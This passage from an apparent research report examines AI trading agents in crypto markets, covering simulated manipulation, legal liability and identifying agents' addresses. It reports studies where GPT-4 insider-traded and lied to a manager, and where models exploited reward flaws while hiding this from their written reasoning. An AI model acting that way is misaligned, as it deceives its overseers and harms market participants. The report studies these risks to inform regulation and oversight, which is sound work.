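The experiment is weak evidence about manipulation. The agents could not affect prices or see other people's orders, and each trained alone, so the manipulator could not front-run other traders or mislead them with false volume. It traded often because the designers rewarded it for doing so. Aldridge and colleagues also used only one training run per setting and compared the graphs by eye. They describe the results as a pilot.

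### Profits from unspoken cooperation

Learning programs can also reduce competition without exchanging messages. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several learning programs had private information about an asset's value. Although each program traded only for its own profit, they settled on cautious trading that earned all of them more than competition would have.

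Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. If both buy heavily, they push the price close to $110 and leave themselves little profit. If both hold back, the price rises more slowly and each earns more. But either trader could earn even more by buying heavily while the other holds back.

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the learners overcame this difficulty. When there was little random trading, the learners could tell from the price whether one of them had traded too aggressively, and the others responded by trading aggressively too, which made it costly to break the pattern. When there was a lot of random trading, this threat was absent, but aggressive strategies sometimes lost heavily through bad luck, and the learners gave up on them too early. They all ended up trading cautiously because they shared this flaw in how they learned.

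A public chain might make the threat more effective, because every trader can see what the others did. For example, learning agents that compete for arbitrage could settle on low bids for a place in the block and keep more of the profit. But Dou and colleagues did not model a blockchain, and new searchers can enter at any time and outbid the existing ones.

### Language models with inside information

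Language models differ from the learners in these simulations because they start with broad knowledge of markets and rules. In 2023 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a language model would break those rules under pressure. The researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the role of a portfolio manager at a fictional firm that needed better results. The model received a tip about an unannounced deal. The researchers had warned it in its instructions that management would be unhappy about insider trading if anyone discovered it.

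According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), GPT-4 traded on an inside tip more often than not, though nobody had told it to. When a fictional manager later asked about inside information, the model stuck to a false explanation for the trade more than 80% of the time, again without being told to lie.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) disputes how much this reveals about the model. The prompt set up a story with a tempting tip and a worried employer, and GPT-4 may have just continued it in a plausible way. The rate of insider trading also changed substantially depending on whether the instructions encouraged profit or strongly discouraged misconduct. Whether a model is only playing a role may matter less to a deployer, since it can still send a real trade. But the experiment used one scenario and a model that is now several generations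 old, so its percentages are not a guide to current agents. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models on lawful trading tasks. The only conduct alerts in 1,680 simulated sessions were for trades in which a model accidentally matched its own order.

### Why MEV may reward such conduct

Sandwich attacks should be easier to learn than most trading strategies. An attacker knows the profit within seconds, and a failed bundle has no effect. The learning agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues tested could not profit when random price movements were large, but a sandwich within a single block is hardly exposed to such movements. An agent that could see pending orders and submit bundles would therefore get fast, clear rewards for attacking users.

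An agent that learns only from its trading profits would have no reason to distinguish a sandwich attack from harmless arbitrage unless its deployer gave it one. Its reward would not include the harm to the victim, the network imposes no penalty for that harm, and a fine or prosecution might come years later, if at all. An agent that studies profitable wallets on the public ledger could copy sandwich attacks along with lawful strategies.

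Wash trading could follow from an even simpler goal. Suppose a deployer tells an agent to maximise its income on an exchange where the rewards for trading volume exceed the fees. The agent could do so by trading with itself. The deployer may have expected it to earn the rewards through ordinary trading, but the instruction did not require that.

There are also practical reasons to doubt that today's agents behave this way. An agent can use only the tools it has, and in ElizaOS even the ability to trade is an optional add-on. Sandwiching is very competitive, and searchers' bots have to react within a twelve-second slot on Ethereum. An agent that makes a decision every five minutes would be too slow. A more capable agent could react in time by writing and running a fast bot, whose trades would look like any other searcher's.

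Agents that seek profit can also make prices more accurate. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the gap between the market price and the asset's fair value shrank steadily as language-model traders replaced traders who acted at random. This held for each of three model families. The agents bought when the asset was too cheap and sold when it was too expensive. They could do this because they had accurate information about its value, which traders in meme coins usually lack.

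The simulations show that an agent given a profit goal can manipulate a market when manipulation is profitable and the agent has the right tools. They give little indication of how often this happens in practice, because researchers chose markets in which manipulation would be profitable. The lack of documented cases on public chains offers little reassurance, because the ledger does not show whether an AI agent, a fixed-rule bot or a person chose a trade.

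### Agents as victims of sandwich attacks

AI agents trading on a DEX face the same sandwich attacks as people. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue that agents are especially vulnerable because, unlike specialised bots, they may not monitor the mempool or try to avoid attackers. They offer no measurements to support this, and an agent whose developer chose a private channel may be safer than a person using a wallet's default settings.

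Mao and colleagues recommend private channels, order-flow auctions and tight slippage tolerances. They estimate that a private channel adds 50 to 200 milliseconds of delay and an auction adds 300 to 800. Those delays matter for arbitrage but not for an agent that trades every few minutes. Slippage tolerance is harder to set, because a very tight one cancels many honest trades when prices are moving. If an agent responds to each cancellation by accepting a worse price, an attacker could make the agent's trades fail until its tolerance is loose enough to exploit.

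Individual trades by the agents on Base were probably too small to cover an attacker's fees. The agents traded about $20 million in roughly 300,000 actions, an average of less than $70 each.

A crowd of similar agents is a better target. During the rush into FEET, the vaults made up to 441 purchases a minute. At the average purchase size, that is nearly $30,000 of buying in a minute, enough to move the price in the example pool by about 3%, and more in a smaller pool. Someone who bought just before the rush could have sold to the agents at a profit.

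Such a rush may be partly predictable. Qwen3-235B can be downloaded, so an outsider could run the same model on the same market data, but would not know the owners' settings or written strategies. Yu and colleagues also cite research showing that agents with public wallet addresses are vulnerable to front-running, because other traders can anticipate what they will do.

The way a platform presents information can make its agents easier to steer. DX Research Group's agents on Hyperliquid saw the three assets that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three most heavily traded. They chose the third-biggest riser 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list of risers, although the two were otherwise similar. A manipulator could try to push a thinly traded asset into third place and sell when the agents buy. Private channels would not protect the agents, because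 the manipulator would not need to see their orders.

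## Proving intent when a learned program places the trade

Most US market-abuse offences depend on what a person knew or wanted. When a fixed-rule bot places the trade, investigators can look for that person's purpose in the bot's instructions. An AI trading agent may have learned to place false orders because they were profitable, even if its instructions were only to make a profit.

### Reading purpose from ordinary code

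A program cannot have a guilty mind in law. Scopino's *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2016) explains that US law treats humans and business entities as persons, but not software. A company knows only what the people acting for it know, so a regulator who needs to prove scienter must find it in at least one human being.

Proving intent is often possible with a fixed-rule program. Michael Coscia's programmer described what Coscia had asked for, the code cancelled only the large orders, and the trading data matched the code. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, Yadav (2016) argues that automation makes familiar kinds of manipulation easier to prove, because every order leaves a record and regulators can demand the program.

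Code is less helpful for proving intent when a lawful strategy produces disruptive trading. For example, a market maker's program may send and cancel thousands of orders because that is the cheapest way to find a good price. Yadav describes how Citadel Securities sent 65,000 orders for one company's shares in under a minute and cancelled all of them. The firm said it had sent them by mistake, and regulators accepted this.

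A court must also decide whose state of mind counts, and at what time. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute. After a fault on a crypto exchange, B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew from writing the program until the trades, and ruled against the exchange. This approach suits a program that only follows its programmer's rules.

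### A strategy that nobody wrote

A model that learns by trial and error stores its strategy in a large set of numbers called weights. Nobody can read these numbers the way they would read a rule such as "cancel the large order when the small one fills".

Rauterberg's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (2025) describes experiments in which learning programs traded in a simulated share market. Each program also held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the average price of all trades weighted by their size. The programs' only goal was profit. Programs using two different learning methods arrived at the same scheme. They traded heavily at a loss to move the benchmark and gained more on their contracts than they lost on the trades.

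Suppose a program has a contract to sell 1,000 ETH at the day's average price. If it loses 3,000 USDC on purchases that raise the average by 5 USDC, the contract brings in 5,000 USDC more, and the program gains 2,000 USDC overall. A person who planned those trades would plausibly have committed manipulation, but the designers of the programs in the simulation had planned only to make a profit. The other traders in the simulation gained from the program's losing trades, so they would have had no reason to report it. The losers were outsiders whose contracts also used the average price.

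Investigators could still examine the agent's trading pattern. If its small orders usually fill and its large ones almost never do, the large orders probably serve to mislead other traders. But this only shows what the orders do in the agent's strategy, and the US offences require that a person intended to mislead traders or recklessly ignored the danger of misleading them.

### A deployer who asks only for returns

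Suppose a deployer gives an agent 500,000 USDC and tells it to maximise returns. The agent can send bundles to Ethereum's builders and trade ether perpetuals on an order-book exchange. It trades normally for two weeks. In the third week it begins sandwiching other people's swaps and layering, which is spoofing with false orders at several prices. In the fifth week the exchange warns the deployer that 40% of the agent's small orders fill but only 0.1% of its large ones. The deployer leaves it running for another month.

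If the exchange is registered with the CFTC, the US spoofing ban applies, but the CFTC must still prove that someone intended to cancel the large orders when the agent placed them, and nobody had that intent in the third and fourth weeks.

After the warning, the CFTC could argue that the deployer adopted the agent's strategy by knowingly continuing to profit from it. The deployer could reply that expecting a program to cancel its orders is different from wanting it to, since honest high-frequency traders also expect to cancel most of their orders. Avoiding the warning would not necessarily protect the deployer. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, though knowing about the cancellations is still not the same as intending them.

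Recklessness can be enough to prove intent under the fraud rules, Rule 180.1 for commodities and Rule 10b-5 for securities. The CFTC defines it as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. A hobbyist who used a consumer app would probably not be reckless by that definition in the third week. A professional trading firm might be, if it knew that learning agents had discovered spoofing in simulations and still gave this agent access to an order book without limits or checks.

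Recklessness is much easier to prove once the deployer has ignored a warning. The Second Circuit has described recklessness as an "egregious refusal to see the obvious, or to investigate the doubtful". However, Scopino notes that the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, also considers whether the person was actually conscious of the risk.

Proof of recklessness would not settle whether the conduct was deceptive. The false orders probably were deceptive under the reasoning in Coscia's case. The sandwich attacks consist of real trades, and US courts might not find them deceptive even if the deployer had personally approved each one.

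If the deployer is a company, different employees may know different things. An engineer may have seen the agent place false orders in a test, while only a manager knew that the same version was trading with real money. According to Scopino, some federal appeals courts require a single employee to have the guilty state of mind, while others combine what several employees knew.

Some US fraud provisions require only negligence, but they fit this case poorly. The one the SEC used in the Rainberry settlement covers the offer or sale of securities, and ether is not a security. Another applies to commodity trading advisers and operators of pooled funds. It could cover a business that runs agents with customers' money, but it protects those customers, not strangers who trade against the agents.

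The deployer is easier to hold liable under EU law. False orders send misleading signals about supply or demand whether a person or a model devised them, so a regulator could act on conduct in the third week as well as the fifth. MAR would probably govern the perpetuals, and MiCA would govern ordinary trades in ether.

The regulator would still have to treat the agent's orders as the deployer's own. That seems reasonable, because the deployer chose the agent, funded it and keeps the profit. MAR's manipulation rules also apply to individuals who take part in a company's decision to trade, but an employee who only switched the agent on could argue that no human decided to place these particular orders. Fault still matters for penalties. Regulators must consider a person's degree of responsibility when setting them, and Germany fines people for manipulation only if they acted intentionally or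 with serious carelessness. It is still uncertain whether the sandwich attacks created an artificial price.

### Developers and model providers

The deployer may have bought the agent from a developer, who connected a language model to trading tools. A separate company, the model provider, may have trained the model for general use. US law can punish people who help others commit market abuse, but generally only if they knew about the abuse and meant to help. In civil cases brought by the SEC, recklessness is enough.

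Prosecutors tried to hold a programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, criminally liable for trading software his company had written for the spoofer Navinder Sarao. In 2019 a judge in Chicago acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy. The jury could not agree on the charges of aiding Sarao, and prosecutors dropped them. Thakkar had built custom software for one trader, so the developer of a general toolkit would be harder to prosecute. Advertising a tool for sandwich attacks would make a developer easier to prosecute.

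Civil claims face similar problems. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation*, investors sued the company behind Uniswap over fraudulent tokens that others had sold through its software. The trial judge compared this to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone had used the car to rob a bank. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the federal claims in 2025.

The model provider is even further removed from the trade, since it may not know that anyone is using its model to trade. It would be more exposed to liability if it sold a model specifically for trading after its own tests had shown that the model placed false orders. The EU's new product-liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they don't cover purely financial losses.

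| Legal theory | Deployer before the warning | Deployer after the warning | Developer | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban, on a registered exchange | No | Arguable | Only for knowing help | Very unlikely |
| US fraud rules: false orders | Only if the danger was obvious | Likely | Only for culpable help | Very unlikely |
| US fraud rules: sandwich attacks | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Very unlikely |
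| EU manipulation rules: false orders | Likely | Likely | Only with a part in the trading | Very unlikely |
| EU manipulation rules: sandwich attacks | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

US law may therefore hold nobody liable for the third and fourth weeks. The developer and the provider cannot be accomplices if no person committed the offence, and the agent is not a person. The rules that make someone liable for a wrongdoer under their control also require another person to have broken the law.

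### Prompts, rewards, reasoning and tests as evidence

The prompt, the written instructions a deployer gives a language model, is the nearest equivalent to Coscia's conversations with his programmer. An instruction to "maximise returns" is weak evidence of a plan to deceive, because nearly every investor wants that. "Use large orders to move the price, and make sure they don't fill" would be close to a confession. A prompt that forbids manipulation helps the deployer, but less if the deployer later learned that the agent was ignoring it. Investigators would also want earlier versions, because a deployer who removed such a ban when profits were low would find the change hard to explain.

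A reward function can also be evidence of intent. Byrd's spoofing experiment based the reward on trading profit, which suggests no wish to mislead anyone. A reward for moving the price while holding few assets would be much more suspicious. An outsider may need expert help to judge a reward function, because a harmless-looking formula can still favour manipulation, as in the simulation where a learner had to finish with no holdings.

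Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent wrote that it would place large sell orders to push the price down and then cancel them, that text would be strong evidence of the orders' purpose. It would also show what the deployer knew, if the deployer had read it.

A trading agent's written reasoning may reveal an intent to manipulate the market, but the absence of any such statement is weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn the reward without doing the work properly. The models exploited the flaw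 in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. An agent that had learned from its trading profits that false orders are profitable might likewise not mention this in its written reasoning.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that a model's written reasoning was much more reliable when the model had to work through several steps to use a hint. A trading agent's written reasoning might therefore reveal a complicated layering plan even if it did not reveal a simple trading habit. Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. OpenAI found in 2025 that when it penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning them. These experiments used models that are now well out of date, so their percentages do not describe current agents.

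Test results can be the best evidence about the agent itself. An investigator could run the same version of the agent in a simulated market and make its large orders likely to fill. If the agent then cancelled them, it probably had not placed them to trade. The investigator could also remove the traders who react to the order book. If the agent then stopped placing large orders, it had probably used them to influence those traders. These tests require a saved copy of the model, its settings and its market data, and they don't show what the deployer wanted.

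Tests that the deployer or developer ran before launch are more useful for proving fault. If a report showed that the agent had spoofed in a simulation, whoever ran the test would find it hard to deny knowing the danger. This gives firms an incentive not to test their agents, because a firm that never tests has no such report. Courts could counter that incentive by treating a professional firm's failure to test as evidence of recklessness.

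### Official statements on responsibility

Regulators have mostly said that a firm remains responsible when it uses AI. FINRA's rules, for example, apply regardless of the technology a broker uses. In December 2025 FINRA warned its members that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets.

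The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might manipulate markets or collude without their managers intending or knowing about it. In September 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would rely on its existing rules for AI, including those that hold senior managers personally accountable. In January 2026 a House of Commons committee asked the FCA to clarify by the end of the year who in a firm is accountable for harm that AI causes.

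These statements are addressed to regulated firms and offer little guidance about a private person who runs an agent with their own ether. California has a wider rule for civil lawsuits. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system have been barred from arguing as a defence that it caused the harm autonomously. A claimant must still prove the rest of the case, including intent where the claim requires it.

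### Proposals to change the fault requirement

Scopino would make more use of CFTC Regulation 166.3, which already requires registered firms to supervise their staff and customer accounts diligently. The CFTC can enforce it without proving scienter, and did so against the currency dealers FXCM in 2011 and FXDD in 2013. Their trading platforms filled orders when the price had moved against the customer but rejected them when it had moved in the customer's favour. The CFTC did not allege fraud, perhaps because scienter would have been hard to prove, but FXCM still paid more than $14 million. CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia wrote that regulators could no longer assume that a violation requires "a person holding the smoking gun".

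The CFTC does not have to prove that the trades were illegal. In a 2001 case it concluded that some suspicious trades were not wash sales, but still penalised the broker for failing to ask about them. A registered firm that ran the agent in the example could be liable for ignoring the fill rates, even if nobody had intended to spoof. But this approach covers only registered firms, and most people who deploy an agent on a DEX with their own money have no such duty.

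A general negligence rule would also cover unregistered deployers. In December 2023 Senator Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which would have removed the scienter requirement when someone's AI system broke the securities laws. The deployer could have avoided liability by showing they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Rauterberg regards this as essentially a negligence standard and supports a shift towards lighter penalties that do not depend on intent. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It would not have covered ordinary trades in ether, because it amended securities law.

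Yadav doubts that a negligence standard works well for automated trading. Programs must act on predictions about the market, so some errors are unavoidable even with care. A lenient standard would give traders little reason to control their programs. A strict one would produce more potential cases than regulators could pursue, and traders might take larger risks to recover what they had spent on precautions. Yadav was writing about programs with preset instructions, and a learned strategy can be even harder to predict. But some precautions against spoofing are simple. The deployer in the example could have limited the agent's cancellations, or stopped it when the large orders never filled.

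Strict liability would make the deployer responsible however careful they had been. Yadav objects that a trading firm cannot predict an error that spreads across several markets in seconds, whereas a toy manufacturer can estimate how many of its toys will be defective and set money aside. A firm that one mistake could bankrupt has little reason to avoid bigger risks. This objection is stronger for market crashes than for sandwich attacks, where the typical victim loses a few dollars and the attacker could easily repay the loss.

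Fletcher (2021), in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, would abandon scienter and base liability on harm to the market. Fletcher argues that an algorithm cannot legally form intent and that the intent of the person behind it is nearly impossible to establish except in the most blatant cases. But harm is difficult to define. A rule based only on price effects would also catch honest traders on an AMM. A rule against orders that mislead others would be easier to apply to layering than to sandwich attacks.

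Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, are concerned that opaque models could manipulate prices or collude independently of the people who run them. Regulators could allow only models whose decisions people can explain, but that could exclude useful models, and Anthropic's results suggest that a model's own explanation may be incomplete. Fletcher also warns against relying mainly on transparency. Removing the intent requirement may not be enough either. EU regulators can already impose fines without proving intent, but *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* doubts that those rules deter manipulation by AI, because abuse is hard to detect across the EU's fragmented markets and opaque models make it harder to attribute.

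Another possibility is to change the penalties. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Tom Lin for heavier penalties when financial firms commit misconduct with AI, and leniency for those that tried to prevent it. The leniency would make firms less reluctant to test agents before launch. Critics of such case-by-case enforcement say it treats similar violations unequally, and Lin accepts that regulators would need to publish clear guidance. Heavier penalties would also do nothing about the third week in the example, when there may be no US violation to punish.

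Under a narrower reform, if a deployer received a specific warning and kept the agent running without investigating, a court would presume that they intended the later false orders unless they could show otherwise. EU law has a precedent in *Spector Photo Group* (2009), where the Court of Justice held that people who trade while they have inside information are presumed to have used it unless they can rebut this. *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) prevents judges in US criminal trials from telling jurors to presume intent, so the reform would have to be limited to civil cases in the US.

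A presumption would give the deployer in the example a strong reason to act in the fifth week, but how well it worked would depend on the quality of the warnings. An exchange might send them to almost everyone to protect itself, and a competitor could send false ones. Many trades that look like sandwich attacks are coincidences, so an alert based on the pattern alone should not be enough to trigger the presumption. A DEX may also have no operator to send warnings, and the deployer may be unknown.

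## Linking an address to an agent and a responsible person

Regulators can warn or fine an agent's deployer only if they can identify the deployer. In a share market, they can start from a suspicious trade and reach a named customer through the broker. On a public blockchain, they start from an address. Anyone can create an address in seconds without giving a name, and one person may use thousands. When an AI agent is trading, identifying the address's owner still doesn't show which model chose the trades or what instructions it was given.

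### What regulators know about a share trade

EU investment firms must tell regulators who their clients are. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) requires them to report an individual client's full name, date of birth and national identifier. For a company, they report its legal entity identifier, a code from an international register. Firms must also identify any algorithm that decided to buy or sell and, separately, any algorithm that decided how to execute the trade, for example on which venue. The UK has kept its own version of the regulation.

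The firm chooses the algorithm's label. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* requires each label to be unique to one set of code or one trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently. A regulator can then see which trades came from the same program, but has to ask the firm what the program does. The rule is hard to apply to an agent that keeps learning, because its strategy can change while its code stays the same. The flag for investment decisions covers only decisions that the firm makes for itself or for clients whose money it manages, so it does not show whether a client's orders came from the client's own AI agent.

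The US Consolidated Audit Trail tracks each order from start to finish, including changes and cancellations, which investigators need in spoofing cases. It took in 154 trillion records in 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) explains that the database no longer has to contain customers' names, addresses or years of birth, following an amendment in January 2026. Each customer still has a code that is the same at every broker. An analyst can therefore see that one customer placed a large sell order through one broker and a small buy order through another, but must ask a broker for the customer's name. Investigators in US share markets now start with a pseudonym, as they do on a public chain, but the US pseudonym covers all of a customer's accounts and a broker knows whose it is.

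Crypto firms with a MiCA licence must keep similar records and hand them over when a regulator asks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1140* (2025) requires them to record the client's identity and any algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision. They must record these details even when they execute a client's order on a platform outside MiCA, which could include a DEX. But people who trade from their own wallets do not need such a firm, and the chain then records only the address, the programs it used and the trade.

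### Grouping addresses by owner

Investigators look for signs that several addresses have the same owner, but each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Clue | Why it suggests one owner | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Common funding | New addresses need ETH for fees and often get it from the owner's other addresses | Thousands of strangers withdraw ETH from the same exchange wallet |
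| Shared contract | Some traders write a private trading program that accepts commands only from their own addresses | A platform may run one program for many customers |
| Timing | One script may open or operate many addresses at once | Unrelated traders react to the same news |
| Payments to an exchange | Exchanges often give each customer a personal deposit address, so two addresses that pay into it probably belong to that customer | The trader may be paying someone else |

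Payments to an exchange are especially useful because they can lead to a name. If the exchange has checked its customer's identity, a regulator can ask whose account received the money.

Owners can hide common funding by sending money through an exchange or another intermediary. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) therefore looks for addresses that behave alike, whether or not money has passed between them. The method turns each address's history into a sequence of coded actions and tests how far a compression program can shrink two sequences together. If C(x) is the compressed size of sequence x, the distance between x and y is:

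(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose the histories of two addresses each compress to 1,000 bytes. If they compress to 1,100 bytes when joined, the distance is 0.1, and the same script may be running both addresses. If they compress only to 1,900 bytes, the distance is 0.9, and the histories have little in common.

Linking addresses by similar behaviour could give wrong results when AI agents do the trading, because the similarity may show only shared software, not a shared owner. For example, the same language model traded for all of the DX Research Group vaults, which had many different owners.

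Careless owners can also undo their own precautions. Railgun is a service on Ethereum that pools deposits to hide which withdrawal belongs to which depositor. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026) links a withdrawal to its depositor when both use the same address, or when money passes directly between the deposit and withdrawal addresses. Users often make these direct transfers because the withdrawal address has run short of funds.

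Records from outside the chain can also help link an address to a person. In 2022, court documents from the bankruptcy of Celsius, a crypto platform, disclosed customers' names with the dates and exact amounts of their transactions. Smirnov, Schmid and Victor (2026), in *Pseudonymity at Risk*, simulated an attack that used such records. Knowing the day, the asset and the exact amount was enough to potentially identify over 85% of depositors' addresses.

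Smirnov and colleagues measure a clue's value in bits, as log₂(N/k), where N is the number of possible addresses and k is the number left after applying the clue. About 216 million Ethereum addresses had been active at least once, so singling out one takes 27.7 bits. A clue that fits one address in a thousand supplies about 10 bits, so three unrelated clues of that kind would usually be enough. The calculation assumes that each person uses one address, but a manipulator probably uses more.

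### How often the grouping is right

Some of the best accuracy tests come from Bitcoin. A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and investigators usually assume that one owner controls them all. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption against address lists that European crypto firms had to give the authorities. For complete groups, precision was 0.36 and recall was 0.44, so the method grouped many addresses that did not belong together and missed many that did.

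The same method scored much better when Müller and colleagues counted only the addresses on the firms' lists. It never merged two firms, and recall rose to 0.71, although one large firm accounted for most of that success. Accuracy figures for address grouping are therefore of little use unless the reader knows how they were measured. These figures also do not apply to Ethereum, where an ordinary transaction comes from a single address and investigators have to use other clues.

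Commercial tracing firms combine several methods with their own labels. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the labels of Chainalysis, the market leader, with records from three illicit services that police had seized. Accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, but fewer than 0.5% were false positives. Chainalysis missed many of the services' addresses but rarely included an address that belonged to someone else. Missing an address is the safer error for a prosecutor, though a manipulator with a few dozen wallets leaves much less evidence than a large criminal marketplace.

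*Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) describes a program that finds people who open many addresses to claim free tokens, and reports scores above 0.9 on every measure. The program's most useful signals include when an address first received money and first made a transaction. These people tend to set up near-identical addresses in bulk, so they are probably easier to catch than traders who want their wallets to look unrelated.

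Errors also add up along a chain of inferences. Suppose an investigator links a spoofing wallet to a second wallet, the second wallet to an exchange account, and the account to the person who placed the orders. If each step is 90% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the whole chain is only about 73% likely to be right. The named customer may have sold the account, lost control of it or received a payment from the trader. The defence in the Uranium Finance trial raised a similar doubt about who was at the keyboard.

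Linking an address to the wrong person can lead to frozen assets or a criminal charge. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) found no internationally binding standards for this kind of evidence at the time, and called on investigators to disclose their methods, software and sources of address labels. Without those details, a defendant cannot check whether an innocent explanation fits the evidence equally well.

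### Three questions about an agent's address

An investigator who suspects an AI agent has to find out whether an AI runs the address, which model and instructions it uses, and who is responsible for it. Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others.

Whether an AI runs an address is partly a matter of degree. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy, from agents that only give advice to agents that manage a portfolio without human approval of individual trades. Trading around the clock suggests automation, but not necessarily AI, because fixed-rule bots do it too. Anyone can read the code of the ElizaOS toolkit, but Yu and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot inspect the settings of a particular agent built with it. A deployer can also replace the model without changing the address.

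*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with the instance could use it to look up safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut the instance down. Identifying the instance matters because two agents built on the same model can have very different instructions. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most warranted where AI systems could have large effects, such as in financial transactions. Since anyone can copy an identifier, a trading venue would also need proof that it belongs to the agent using it.

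### The ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible chains. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. According to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, registration works as follows:

1. Someone creates a unique token that represents the agent. Whoever holds the token owns the registration and can transfer it.
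2. The owner links the token to a file that describes the agent and lists the services it offers.
3. The agent's payment address is the owner's by default. To use a different one, the owner must provide a signature from the new address.
4. Clients can rate the agent in a second registry. A third registry is meant to hold independent checks of its work.

These steps prove who controls the token and the payment address, but not that an AI exists, that the description is true or who the owner is. The token holder may not be the agent's operator, because some platforms register agents in bulk and pass the tokens on. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) includes each token's transfer history, so an investigator can at least trace earlier owners' addresses.

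By 13 May 2026, people had registered 173,473 agents on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. Among agents with a usable description, 67.1% advertised trading or other decentralised finance, but most of these used one of two template texts.

The ratings are a poor guide to an agent's conduct. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base as probable fake accounts acting together. The registry does not let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another address, and a typical rating costs less than six cents. The registry also accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, one new rating of (n + 1)t − nm moves the average to t. The most-rated agent had 1,552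 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would cut its average to zero.

### Signed credentials and hardware attestation

A signed credential can connect an agent to a real person. An issuer, such as a bank, checks the person's identity and signs a digital statement that the person has authorised a particular agent. A venue can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) suggests separate credentials for the user and the agent, plus a third that states what the agent may do. The credential does not show which software is using the agent's key, and its holder may have lent their identity to someone else.

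Standards for this kind of authorisation are at an early stage of adoption. Mao and colleagues found that one such standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets agents prove that they have permission to pay, had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026.

Hardware attestation can provide evidence of which code controls an address. A secure processor loads the agent into protected memory, computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. If the agent creates its wallet key inside the protected memory, the signed statement can include the wallet's address. A verifier then knows that the published code controls that address. For a learned model, the fingerprint must also cover the weights and instructions, because the same code can run a harmless model or a manipulative one. If the agent calls a model on another company's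 server, attestation of the agent's own code does not show which model produced the response.

The signature is reliable only if the hardware keeps the signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted signing keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which deployers have if they run the agent on their own hardware. ERC-8004's third registry could record attestations, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the three chains by May 2026.

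| | Is it an AI? | Which model and instructions? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU algorithm flag | Shows only that an algorithm decided | The regulator must ask the firm | The reporting firm |
| ERC-8004 registration | The owner's claim | The owner's claim | An address, with no verified name |
| Signed credential | Only if the issuer checked | Only if the issuer checked | A verified person |
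| Hardware attestation | Yes, if the model runs inside | Yes, if the fingerprint covers both | Not shown |

A credential and an attestation together could answer all three questions if the deployer cooperates. But an unregistered agent can still create an address and trade in any open pool. A deployer can also register one agent to appear compliant and run the abusive strategy from another address. A pool could refuse traders without a credential, but anyone can open a rival pool that accepts them.

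### Agents whose keys no person holds

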